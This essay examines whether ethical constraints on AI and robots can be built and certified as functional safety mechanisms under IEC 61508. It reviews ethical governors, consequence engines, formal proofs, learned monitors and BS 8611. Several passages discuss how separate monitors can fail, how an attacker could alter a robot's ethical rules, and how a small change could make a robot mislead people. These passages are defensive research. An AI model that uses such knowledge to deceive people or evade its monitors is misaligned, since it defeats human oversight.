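# Should ethical constraints on AI be engineered as certified safety functions?

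## Functional safety and what it would mean to apply it to ethics

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a device detecting danger and acting on it in time. For example, a sensor that cuts the current to an electric motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Thicker insulation guards against the same hazard, but engineers don't count it as functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything. The example is from IEC (2004), *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, a short guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission to its standard. IEC 61508 first appeared in 1998 and underlies the rules for chemical plants, railways, cars and factory machinery.

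The functional safety standard IEC 61508 grew out of doubts about software. Before the 1980s, engineers built protective logic from electromechanical relays, whose behaviour they found fairly easy to follow and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that faults in a program could stay hidden for long periods and that there was no agreed way to look for them. Lundteigen's university text on the standard, *Functional Safety* (2026), describes IEC 61508 as the industry's joint answer, a fixed sequence of steps that lets people rely on programmable protection because they can inspect how it was developed.

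AI systems raise a similar doubt, but some of the limits people want to place on them are also ethical constraints, meaning limits that rest on a moral reason, such as a ban on deceiving the user. It is hard to judge whether the old sequence can handle these limits until we have seen it applied to something simple.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

Lundteigen uses a tank in a process plant to teach the sequence. A mixture of gas and liquid flows into the tank and separates, while a control system adjusts valves to keep conditions right. The sequence starts before anyone has designed any protection.

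The first step is hazard analysis, in which people who know the design, operation and maintenance of the equipment meet to search systematically for hazards, or potential sources of harm. In a widely used method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they go through the plant section by section and pair a quantity such as flow, pressure or temperature with a guideword such as "none", "more", "less", "reverse" or "late". For "more pressure", they ask how the pressure in the tank could rise too far. It could do so if an outlet valve closes when it should not. The mixture keeps coming in, the tank may burst, and the gas may explode. The team estimates that the valve will close wrongly about once a year.

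Next they need a limit on the risk. IEC 61508 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, based on the "current values of society". Companies and regulators turn this into a numerical limit. For the tank, Lundteigen assumes a limit of one overpressure event in 1,000 years.

British law requires employers to do more than meet a numerical target for risk. They must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, traces the phrase to Lord Asquith's judgment in a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. Asquith weighed the risk against the time, trouble and money needed to avert it, and held that the employer could stop only where this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers represent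 the principle as three bands of risk. Risk in the top band is unacceptable, however difficult or expensive it is to reduce. Risk in the bottom band requires no further work. In the middle band, the owner must keep adding measures until the sacrifice needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the resulting improvement in safety.

Ladkin, a safety engineer, thinks the definition of tolerable risk is vague on central points because it doesn't specify who has to accept the risk or how to find out what a society's values are. At the time, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads and Germans kept driving, so on one reading of the standard the roads were safe. But the police and the state were campaigning to reduce the deaths, which suggests that society had not accepted them.

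The event at the tank happens once a year and the limit is once in 1,000 years, so the team must cut its frequency by a factor of 1,000. It is better to design the hazard out where possible. Otherwise, engineers add a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm. Here the safety function is a pressure trip. A transmitter measures the pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a set limit, and a valve shuts off the inflow if the reading is above that limit. The tank also has a mechanical relief valve, which opens at high pressure and lets gas out to a flare.

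The IEC specifies separately what a safety function must do and how likely it must be to do it. Its guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The function is that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The requirement also includes a grade, "SIL2", for how reliably this must happen.

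SIL stands for safety integrity level. There are four.

| Level | Probability that the function fails when needed (fewer than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.0000001 to 0.00000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 0.00000001 to 0.000000001 |

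The left-hand scale suits a function that acts only when needed, like the pressure trip. For a function that acts often or continuously, such as railway signalling, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. On that scale, SIL 1 means one dangerous failure in roughly 11 to 114 years of running, and SIL 4 means more than 11,000 years between failures. Some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic and do not use it. People fall at the low end of the left-hand scale. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator responding to an alarm will typically fail one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

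The team can now share out the factor of 1,000. Lundteigen gives 100 to the trip and 10 to the relief valve:

1 event a year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 event in 1,000 years.

A failure probability of exactly 1 in 100 is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, so the cautious choice is to require SIL 2 for the trip. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standard covers only electrical and programmable equipment. If the owner had set the limit at once in 10,000 years, the plant would need a better trip or another safety function.

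### Random and systematic failure

A grade of SIL 2 shapes the design in two quite different ways, because protective equipment fails in two quite different ways.

Some failures are random. Nobody can predict when a particular part will wear out, though the failure rate across many parts is fairly steady. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) notes that a shutdown valve may fail to close, close late, close when nothing is wrong, or leak when shut. Such a fault can go unnoticed for months in a safety function that is waiting to be used, so operators test it at intervals. Designers also add redundant parts. In the tank example, one pressure transmitter is not enough for SIL 2. It is a complex device, and 15 per cent of its failures would be both dangerous and undetected by its own diagnostics, so the rules require a second transmitter, with either one able to trigger the shutdown.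 The logic unit and the valve each meet the requirement without a duplicate.

Other failures are systematic. They come from a mistake in the specification or design and recur whenever the same conditions do. If an engineer sets the trip limit above the pressure at which the tank bursts, the trip will fail every time, and so will a second identical trip. Testing for worn parts will not find the mistake.

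The probabilities in the table apply only to random hardware faults. Adler and Klaes (2022) stress in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that the standard treats every software fault as systematic and sets no target figure for it. For software, the SIL determines how much care is required, and tables in the standard match development techniques to each level. For instance, the standard makes no recommendation on computer-aided checking of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 1 or 2, but strongly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4.

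Ladkin objects that nobody has shown that a particular technique produces software with a particular failure rate. Two independent analyses in 1993 also found it infeasible to establish by testing alone that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, which is where SIL 1 begins on the hourly scale. Many engineers therefore distrust SILs for software even when the concern is physical harm such as a burst tank. Anyone who wants to give an ethical constraint a SIL must deal with that dispute as well as any new one.

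### Independence

The calculation that gave one event in 1,000 years multiplied two failure probabilities, which is valid only if the trip and the relief valve fail independently. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats two or more protections at once. Suppose ice in a shared pipe disabled both devices on one demand in 200. The tank would then overpressurise at least once in 200 years, five times the tolerated rate, however reliable each device was by itself.

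Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that it shares no potential common-cause failure with the other layers they claim. HSE's guidance is a little looser, asking for "sufficiently independent" systems, but it calls for attention to a wide range of shared elements: power supplies, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and staff. The defences it suggests include physical separation and diverse technology, which is one reason to pair an electronic trip with a mechanical valve.

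Engineers separate the safety function from the ordinary controller for the same reason. If the trip and the controller shared a pressure gauge, one stuck gauge could let the pressure rise and also hide the rise from the trip. Machine builders can likewise install a light curtain around a robot arm to sense a person entering the cell, and wire it to a safety controller separate from the one that moves the arm.

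### Verification and outside assessment

At each design stage, engineers verify the result against the requirements from the previous stage. They recalculate the failure probability of the whole chain, from transmitter to valve. Before start-up, they test the whole installation on site.

People from outside the project, often from an external company, then carry out a functional safety assessment. They spot-check the main documents, interview staff, and ask whether the chosen methods fit the plant and whether anyone has overlooked something. The process industry requires one such assessment before start-up and others at intervals during operation. Certification companies such as TÜV and Exida also issue "SIL certificates" for manufacturers' components. As HSE points out, a certificate for a transmitter does not certify the tank, so the owner still has to show that the complete safety function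 reaches its required level.

The work continues for as long as the plant runs, which may be ten to thirty years. Staff record every failure and recalculate the trip's reliability. If it is lower than promised, they test the trip more often or replace parts of it. If they change the trip limit, they may have to return to the hazard analysis.

All of this assumes that the function is simple enough for people to specify and check. The 2010 edition of the standard, which is still in force, does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen. The draft third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, permits some kinds of AI under certain conditions.

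### A care robot and a refusal

A home robot might remind an older person who lives alone to take prescribed medicine at set times. If the person refuses, the robot must not coerce them, for example by standing in the doorway or nagging until they give in. It also must not deceive them, for example by calling the tablet a vitamin.

Much of this robot's safety is ordinary engineering. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) think nursing robots that give medicine or carry patients would surely need a safety integrity level (SIL). They argue that hazard analysis treats any controller as a black box and considers only the consequences of its failure. For example, a double dose does the same damage whether a neural network or a relay caused it.

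The refusal is different. Suppose the robot lies and the user takes the right tablet at the right time. IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and the user has suffered neither, so nothing hazardous has happened by the standard's definitions. The lie may even have improved the user's health. Counting the lie as harmful would require a broader definition of harm, like the one in the British robot standard BS 8611.

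With that done, the search for hazards seems to carry over quite well. Lundteigen notes that HAZOP works for most processes in which something flows, including data and sequences of activities, and a conversation is close enough to such a process. A team could apply the guidewords to the reminder. "None" gives a robot that never mentions the tablet. "More" gives one that mentions it every two minutes until the user gives in. "Other than" gives a false statement, and "as well as" gives a true reminder with a hint that the family will hear about the refusal. A few people with experience of home care could probably extend the list in an afternoon.

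Writing the requirement is harder. A switch registers whether the blade's cover has risen 5 millimetres. The robot's requirement would have to begin "when the user has refused", but "not now", a joke or a silence may or may not be a refusal. The forbidden behaviour is no easier to measure. A transmitter reads pressure directly, whereas whether a sentence deceives depends on what it leads a particular listener to believe, and even a true sentence can deceive.

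It is also unclear what the safe state would be. The robot could drop the subject and leave the tablet on the table, which would end the coercion and the deception, but a user who misses heart medicine may be in physical danger. Engineers already know that protecting against one hazard can increase another. Ladkin describes an experimental jet fuel that burned less fiercely after a crash but needed new delivery equipment, which might have made engines more likely to fail in flight. The standard considers each hazardous event separately and gives no guidance on such trade-offs. The robot's case is further complicated because a risk to health and a wrong done to a person are different kinds of thing.

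A user who refuses twice a week makes about a hundred demands a year on the function that prevents the lie, so the function is rated on the hourly scale. Across 100,000 homes, a function that just met SIL 1 would fail dangerously about 8,800 times a year, and one at the top of the SIL 1 range about 880 times. Society calls some number of burst tanks "tolerable", but whether it can say the same of lies to patients is a moral question that cannot be settled by calculation. If the number of lies must be zero, no SIL is strict enough, because even SIL 4 allows some failures.

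The figure may not mean much anyway. A robot whose software leads it to lie to one reluctant user will tend to lie again in similar circumstances, in every home that runs the same software. That looks like a systematic failure, and the standard gives no probabilities for those. Braband and Schäbe, by contrast, treat AI errors as statistical and count them toward the same failure-rate limit as random hardware failures. Their proposal needs test situations that represent real use, which may be hard to collect for users' refusals at home.

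Making the monitor independent is also difficult. Engineers trust the pressure trip in large part because it is far simpler than the plant it guards. A monitor that catches misleading sentences may need to follow the conversation about as well as the robot does. If its makers trained it on the same data as the robot, it might also miss the same lies, much as two identical trips can share the same wrong setting.

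An outside assessor could do much of the usual job, such as checking that the team held its workshop, wrote down its requirements and tested the robot with people who say no. But the tank's assessor can also check against a limit of once in 1,000 years, which is backed by a regulator. It is unclear who has the standing to set the corresponding limit for the robot.

### Four claims and four positions

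The proposal to engineer ethical constraints as certified safety functions therefore contains at least four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others:

1. A structured analysis, made before the system is in use, can find the ethical hazards.
2. People can grade those hazards, and so say how reliably a system must avoid each one.
3. A function separate from the AI can prevent them.
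4. An outside body can certify the result.

The robot example gives some support to the first claim and raises problems for the other three, but one example can't settle any of them. People who have worked on the problem have taken four different approaches.

Some engineers want to build ethical constraints as separate, verified functions, such as an "ethical governor" that checks an AI system's proposed actions and can block them. Others, including those who follow BS 8611, want designers to look for ethical hazards and reduce them, without issuing a certificate. A third group asks developers for a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is ethically acceptable in a stated use. A fourth group holds that ethics involves more than avoiding hazards, so even a complete set of working safety functions would not cover all of it.

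## The case for building ethical constraints as separate, verified functions

Engineers check software far more strictly when a fault could kill someone than when it runs in an office. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues want the same strictness for what they call ethically critical systems, meaning any system that could damage a value important to the community it serves, such as safety, privacy, dignity or free will. On their view, a robot that might humiliate a patient needs validation as strict as one that might crush a hand.

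Nobody can check a whole robot as strictly as certification requires, because software that plans or learns is very hard to verify. Bremner and colleagues therefore put the ethical rules in a separate layer that can overrule the rest of the controller. This layer is small enough for people to read and for a computer to check separately from the rest. A pressure trip on a tank works on the same principle.

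Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. They make the more modest claim that engineers can show that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has.

### A governor with a veto

Around 2009, Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed the first working example, an "ethical governor" for automated targeting systems. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how it worked.

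The governor was a separate module that intercepted commands from the software planning an attack. If a command involved lethal force, the governor gathered information about the situation, turned it into logical statements, and tested them against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some constraints were prohibitions, such as a ban on firing at a certain kind of building, and others were obligations that the attack had to fulfil. The governor vetoed the command if it violated any prohibition or left any obligation unfulfilled. If the command passed, the governor searched for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that was most likely to destroy the target while doing the least damage to anything else.

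Arkin's governor is close to a safety function because it has an input, a limit and the power to block an action. Its weak point is the input. A ban on firing at hospitals protects nobody if the governor never receives the information that a building is a hospital. Arkin's group openly assumed accurate target discrimination "despite the fog of war", and their case studies supplied the governor with the relevant facts in advance, so they in effect tested its logic with perfect input.

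Shim and Arkin later adapted the design for health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss cues they would normally read from a face, and the relationship can suffer. In this version, the governor monitors the conversation between patient and caregiver for signs such as raised voices, and uses a set of rules to select a remark or gesture to intervene with.

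### The consequence engine

A pure veto can only block actions, so it cannot help when the robot ought to act. It can keep a robot from pushing a person into a hole, but it cannot send the robot forward to stop a person who is about to walk into one.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, thought until 2014 that a moral machine was impossible. Winfield explains the change of mind in a 2025 talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. Someone who sees a stranger about to step into a hole in the pavement will usually intervene, partly out of kindness and partly because people can predict what will happen next. Roboticists already made such predictions with simulators, which they use to test code before running it on a real machine. Winfield's group put a simulator inside the robot and called the result a consequence engine.

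The engine runs in parallel with the robot's ordinary controller. It contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot and anyone nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's real control program. It works in a loop:

1. It takes one action that the robot could perform next.
2. It simulates what would then happen to the robot and to the person.
3. It scores each outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).
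4. It repeats this for the other possible actions, and a short ethical rule then changes which action the controller selects.

The robots can typically get through about 30 actions every half second, and then the loop starts again.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible moves. A collision scores 4 and a fall into the hole scores 10.

| Robot's next action | Predicted result | Score for robot | Score for person |
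|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Person falls | 0 | 10 |
| Turn left | Person falls | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | Both fall | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | They collide | 4 | 4 |

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) give the rule in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe by default. Otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest score for the person. Here that means moving ahead and to the right, although standing still would be better for the robot. The "collision" is usually harmless because the person will normally stop or swerve to avoid it.

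The designers' choice of scores can affect whether a robot protects a person. Going ahead and right also has the lowest combined score, 8 against 10, 10 and 20, so a robot that minimised the total would make the same move. But if the designers had scored a collision at 6, the total for that move would be 12. A robot minimising the total would then stand still and let the person fall, while a robot that put the person first would still step in. The group's first robots used a weighted sum, with weights chosen to put people first. Bremner and colleagues later replaced the sum with an explicit order of priorities, because readers can check it more easily than a set of weights.

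### What happened in the trials

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. A danger zone on the floor served as the hole, and other e-pucks stood in for people. The stand-ins moved towards the hole but turned aside to avoid obstacles. When there was only one stand-in, the robot with the engine intercepted it on every run.

The group then sent two stand-ins towards the hole. According to Dennis and colleagues, the robot rescued at least one in about 58 per cent of runs, including both in 9 per cent, and neither in the other 42 per cent or so. The results depended partly on noise, on which stand-in moved first, and on whether the robot had time to reach both. But the engine also made a new decision every half second, and in many runs the robot kept switching between the two stand-ins. Winfield describes one run in which it could easily have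 reached the second stand-in but failed to, so both fell.

The robot dithered because it applied the rule afresh each time, not because any part had broken. Its designers had not programmed it to stick with a decision, so this was a systematic failure, the kind functional safety engineers worry about most. The designers could remove this fault fairly easily, for instance by making the robot finish one rescue before considering another.

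Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanical Conscience* that ethical governors and consequence engines have a wider weakness, because they judge single actions or short plans and so miss harm that builds up over a long course of behaviour. For example, each reminder from a care robot to take a tablet is harmless on its own, but thirty in an hour amount to coercion. They propose instead a filter that changes each action as little as possible to keep it within the norms, with a running total of how far the system has departed from them.

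Vanderelst and Winfield moved the engine to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), they report four experiments in which one NAO kept another, standing in for a human, from harm. Bremner and colleagues then rebuilt the experiments with their explicit priorities. They illustrated these with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third.

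The arena measured 3 metres by 2.5 metres and held one safe object and one dangerous one. When its own program sent it to the dangerous object, the robot went to the safe one instead. It obeyed, however, when the stand-in ordered it to the dangerous object. When the stand-in headed for the dangerous object, the robot crossed its path and made it stop. The robot did this even when it was under orders to go elsewhere, and carried out the order afterwards. A fifth experiment added a rule favouring early arrival at the meeting point, and the robot then blocked the path squarely instead of arriving from the side.

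Bremner and colleagues report one run of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several. The conditions were also favourable, since overhead cameras tracked everything and the robot walked at 4 centimetres a second, twice the speed of the stand-in. The trials show that the mechanism works, but they don't establish a failure rate. It would take about 29 successful rescues in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the robot fails less than one time in ten, which is the weakest requirement in the SIL table.

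### What the proofs cover

Another argument for a separate layer is that, if it is small enough, it can be proved correct as well as tested in trials. These researchers use model checking, in which a program works through every state a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds in all of them. This is a form of exhaustive testing, so the number of states must be finite.

Dennis and colleagues therefore rewrote the consequence engine and placed it in a much simpler world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could reach any square in one move. At each step, two people each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

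They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the claim was false. The hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. One of the two people never fell, and the other fell with a probability of about 72 per cent, which is very different from the e-puck results. They did prove that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that this person has fallen into the hole.

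Next they checked the engine by itself, outside the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with some mix of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. An action can have any of 16 mixes, so four actions give 65,536 combinations. The model checker confirmed that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a person in the hole only when it predicts the same for every alternative, which no number of e-puck runs could have established.

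Bremner and colleagues checked the decision rules from the NAO robots, using software that automatically translated the robots' own code into a model. With two options, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three options, the number of states grew so quickly that they gave up after a week. They succeeded only by assuming that if option A beats B and B beats C in the robot's comparisons, then A beats C. Even then, the model had 1.7 million states, and each property took about three days to check on a desktop computer.

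This module is small, so the three days are a reason to worry about how the method scales. Bremner and colleagues consider three options sufficient because the layer adds three of its own in an emergency, but in the rescue trials it chose among five. The failed attempts were still useful because, without the assumption of consistency, the checker quickly found cases in which the module would choose nothing.

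The proofs also cover only what happens after the simulator has made its predictions. For the NAO robots, the simulator modelled a person as walking in a straight line towards one of the objects, not knowing which object is dangerous, and stopping within half a metre of the robot. A real person might step round the robot, carry on and get hurt, and the proof would still hold. The engine of Dennis and colleagues also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose an action that leaves it with only bad options. It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and it relies on priorities set outside the engine.

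Bremner and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that engineers can run a second program on the working robot to check whether the world matches the proof's assumptions and to react when it doesn't. This would at least reveal when the proof no longer applied. Designers of a pressure trip face the same problem, since a proof about the logic unit doesn't show that the transmitter reads correctly. They address it with failure data from transmitters already in use, but nobody has comparable data on how often a simulated pedestrian differs from a real one.

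### From falls to refusals

The robots in these trials protected people by blocking their path. A care robot must not do that to someone who has refused a tablet. But the scoring table doesn't account for coercion, so if the designers scored a missed tablet at 10 and a blocked doorway at 4, the same rule would make the robot block the doorway.

Dennis and Fisher accept that simulation suits some values better than others. It can predict whether someone will fall, but it is a poor way to detect a threat to a person's free will or to work out who in a family should learn what. In their example, a home robot whose owner smokes might first make sure the owner knows the dangers, but should then let the owner smoke in peace. The robot has to find out what the owner knows and wants, which it cannot do by tracking where the owner walks.

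In *On internal models, part 2* (2014), Winfield called the e-puck robot "minimally ethical" and did not expect an ethicist to accept it as ethical in any formal sense. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper was a little more generous. In comments Winfield quotes in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), a Robohub article, she said the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action. That is a weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action overall.

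The GenEth system, by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, is a closer match to the care robot. Professional ethicists told the system what a machine should do in sample dilemmas, and a learning program derived a general principle from their answers. The Andersons then connected it to a simulated NAO robot that had six possible actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine, alerting an overseer and recharging itself. GenEth scores each action on several features, including harm, good and respect for autonomy, and uses the principle to compare the scores. Under the principle, a small gain in safety might justify a large loss of privacy. GenEth can also explain its choices in terms of these features.

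Designers can add a column for autonomy, but something has to supply the entries. Dennis and Fisher observe that the case studies in this field either gather evidence in very simple ways or have it supplied from outside. The unverified part of the system still has to determine whether "not now" counts as a refusal.

### Hazard analysis for AI systems

The robot builders started with a rule and built a machine to follow it, whereas functional safety starts by looking for hazards. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies this hazard-first approach to current AI, including large language models. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits and reposted it in June 2026.

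Khlaaf follows the usual order of work, from hazards and tolerable risk to safety functions with target SILs, and includes ethical hazards. One example is a language model whose biased output harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the hazard's severity as "critical", a category that also covers manipulation and radicalisation, and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in 1,000 and one in ten. A team would rank the hazards by severity and likelihood, add protective measures, and rate them again.

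Khlaaf also gives a reason for keeping protection separate even in systems trained to behave well. She classes value alignment, the effort to make a system pursue human values, as a system requirement because it concerns what the system should do, though AI developers often treat it as safety. Safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does what its makers intended. For a self-driving car, one system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. On this view, a care robot trained to be honest may still need a separate check on deception, just as a tank with a good control system still needs a trip.

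Khlaaf would have a team assess each intended use separately, under stated operating conditions. Aviation authorities similarly certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. A home robot that gives medicine reminders might therefore be assessable even if a general-purpose chatbot is not.

Khlaaf acknowledges two obstacles. First, analysts can't yet quantify new and unpredictable AI failures, including ethical ones, so they struggle to say what risk is tolerable. Second, the methods engineers use to gain confidence in software, such as formal verification, don't transfer to machine-learning models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A separate checker avoids this second obstacle if it is made of explicit rules, but not if it is itself a learned model.

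### A learned governor for robot arms

The newest governor has that problem. In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) put a small language model in the checker to make it more adaptable than fixed rules. They trained the model on a public collection of sentences describing morally acceptable and unacceptable actions.

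The governor reads a written description of the robot arm's next task, and the model estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

risk = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely label, and variance measures how far apart the two labels' probabilities are. A task with a 90 per cent probability of being unsafe scores about 0.6, and one with a 10 per cent probability scores a little over 0.1. If the score is below a set threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, the governor overrides the command and moves the arm to a safe pose.

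With only two labels, the score always rises with the probability of "unsafe", so any threshold on the score is equivalent to some threshold on that probability. The formula's other two terms don't change which of two tasks the governor ranks as riskier.

Tests of the governor used text descriptions and simulated arm tasks, and large-scale trials on real robots are left for future work. The model correctly labelled 1,173 acceptable descriptions and 866 unsafe ones, but it flagged 324 acceptable descriptions as unsafe and passed 419 unsafe ones, for an overall accuracy of about 73 per cent. It missed about a third of the unsafe cases, while even SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten. A stricter threshold would catch more unsafe tasks, but it would also stop more harmless ones, and the model already wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the acceptable descriptions.

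The errors may also be worse in practice. During training, the model's error fell almost to zero on the sentences it was trained on but roughly tripled on new ones. The paper acknowledges that this is overfitting, meaning the model had partly memorised its examples. The model also judges only the wording of a task. "Move the box to the shelf" reads the same whether or not somebody's hand is in the way, so the arm would still need ordinary sensors and a physical safety system.

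This governor keeps the separation and the safe state from the original idea but gives up the verification, which was the main reason for having a separate part. Unlike the consequence engine, it does attempt to judge situations described in ordinary language, which a check on deception would also have to do. A further problem is that a learned checker might make the same mistakes as the system it checks.

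### The builders' doubts

Some of the most serious objections have come from the people who built these robots. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe an experiment in which a NAO robot helped a stand-in human choose between two positions on the floor by pointing out the right one when the stand-in headed for the wrong one. A very small change to the program was enough to make the robot compete with the stand-in or mislead it. Vanderelst and Winfield think this is unavoidable, because a robot that protects people must be able to predict what will hurt them and how they will react to it, and the same knowledge would serve someone who wanted to exploit them. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that governance backed by law is necessary.

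Winfield set out three risks of ethical robots in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), also on Robohub. First, a dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits vulnerable users. Fear of exposure would discourage this, and ethical standards would help honest manufacturers. Second, a user or technician might choose bad settings, by accident or on purpose. Designers could prevent this by making the ethical rules impossible to adjust. The third and most serious risk is that an attacker might alter the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption and making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server would help, but Winfield doubts that either would stop a determined attacker.

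The server idea raises the question of what the robot should do when the confirmation fails. Vanderelst and Winfield would have the robot shut down, whereas in the 2018 article it carries on without its ethical functions. Shutting down is the usual way to reach a safe state, at least for a machine that can stop safely. Carrying on is like running the tank with the trip disconnected, although it does stop the attacker from using the altered rules.

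Two years before the article, Winfield believed that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but by 2018 seriously doubted whether anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. In the title of the 2025 talk, Winfield wrote that we "probably shouldn't" make ethical robots. In the talk, Winfield noted that no ethical robots were in use in the real world and called the ethics of the people who make and use robots a much more pressing concern.

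Defenders of separate ethical functions can reply that attackers threaten every programmable machine. Khlaaf counts a security threat as a type of hazard, so the hazard analysis would cover tampering too. Winfield accepts that robots without explicit ethics are also vulnerable, but argues that turning such robots into weapons is much harder. An explicitly ethical robot is directed by a few rules, so an attacker only has to change those. This is awkward for the whole position, because the small number of rules is also what makes the module possible to verify.

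A better reply, in my view of the evidence's balance, is to give the module less power.

 

An attacker gains less by disabling a robot's veto than by taking over its consequence engine. Disabling the veto leaves the robot as it would have been without one, while taking over the engine gives the attacker a planner that predicts how people will react. A veto can enforce bans on deception, coercion and secret monitoring because these mostly require a robot to hold back, although Bremner and colleagues rejected a pure veto because a robot must sometimes act to prevent harm. A veto would still carry some risk, since a monitor that can tell whether a sentence will mislead a particular listener would also be useful to a swindler.

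The layer that Bremner and colleagues built also includes an "ethical black box", which records the options the robot considered, their scores and the rule used to choose between them. They recommend letting outsiders read such records, which would make it harder for a manufacturer to hide a changed rule. This would work only if someone had the right to inspect the records and the power to act on them, so Vanderelst and Winfield's demand for governance applies here too. Winfield has since helped to draft standards on transparency and ethical risk assessment, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

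## The case for assessing ethical risk without certifying it: BS 8611 and other robot standards

A team that follows BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, looks for ways its robot could do ethical harm, judges how much each one matters, and changes the design to reduce the risk. The guide requires no governor or proofs, and nobody assigns an integrity level or issues a certificate at the end. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it in April 2016. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. Robohub (2016) compared its language to that of a health and safety manual.

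The case for assessing ethical risk without certifying it starts from the difference between finding a hazard and certifying that someone has controlled it. Finding hazards takes people who can imagine things going wrong, and they can imagine a humiliated patient about as easily as a burst tank. Certification takes a requirement exact enough for an outsider to test, and an integrity level also requires failures that someone can count. On this view, designers should use hazard analysis for ethics now and do without certification and integrity levels, at least until someone learns to write such requirements.

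### Harm, hazard and risk in BS 8611

IEC 61508 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which excludes a lie that gets a patient to take the right tablet. BS 8611 adds ethical harm, which is anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

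These definitions closely follow the safety standards but treat severity differently. IEC 61508 includes severity in the risk, whereas BS 8611 attaches it to the exposure and defines risk as only a probability. On a strict reading, a robot that will probably irritate its user a little poses a greater ethical risk than one that might, very occasionally, turn a family against each other. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, but the wording makes it easy to grade hazards by likelihood alone.

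The 2016 edition centres on a table of 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction, loss of trust, invasion of privacy, loss of jobs and anthropomorphisation, which here means encouraging people to treat a machine as a person. Robohub also mentions self-learning systems that exceed their remit.

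For each hazard, the table gives a risk, a mitigation, a comment and a way of checking the result. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on an engineering trade site, reproduces one row. The hazard is that a robot trusts a human when it shouldn't, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The suggested mitigation is a model of appropriate human control. The comment adds that the robot should be able to reach a safe state whatever else it is doing. The suggested checks are software verification and asking experts.

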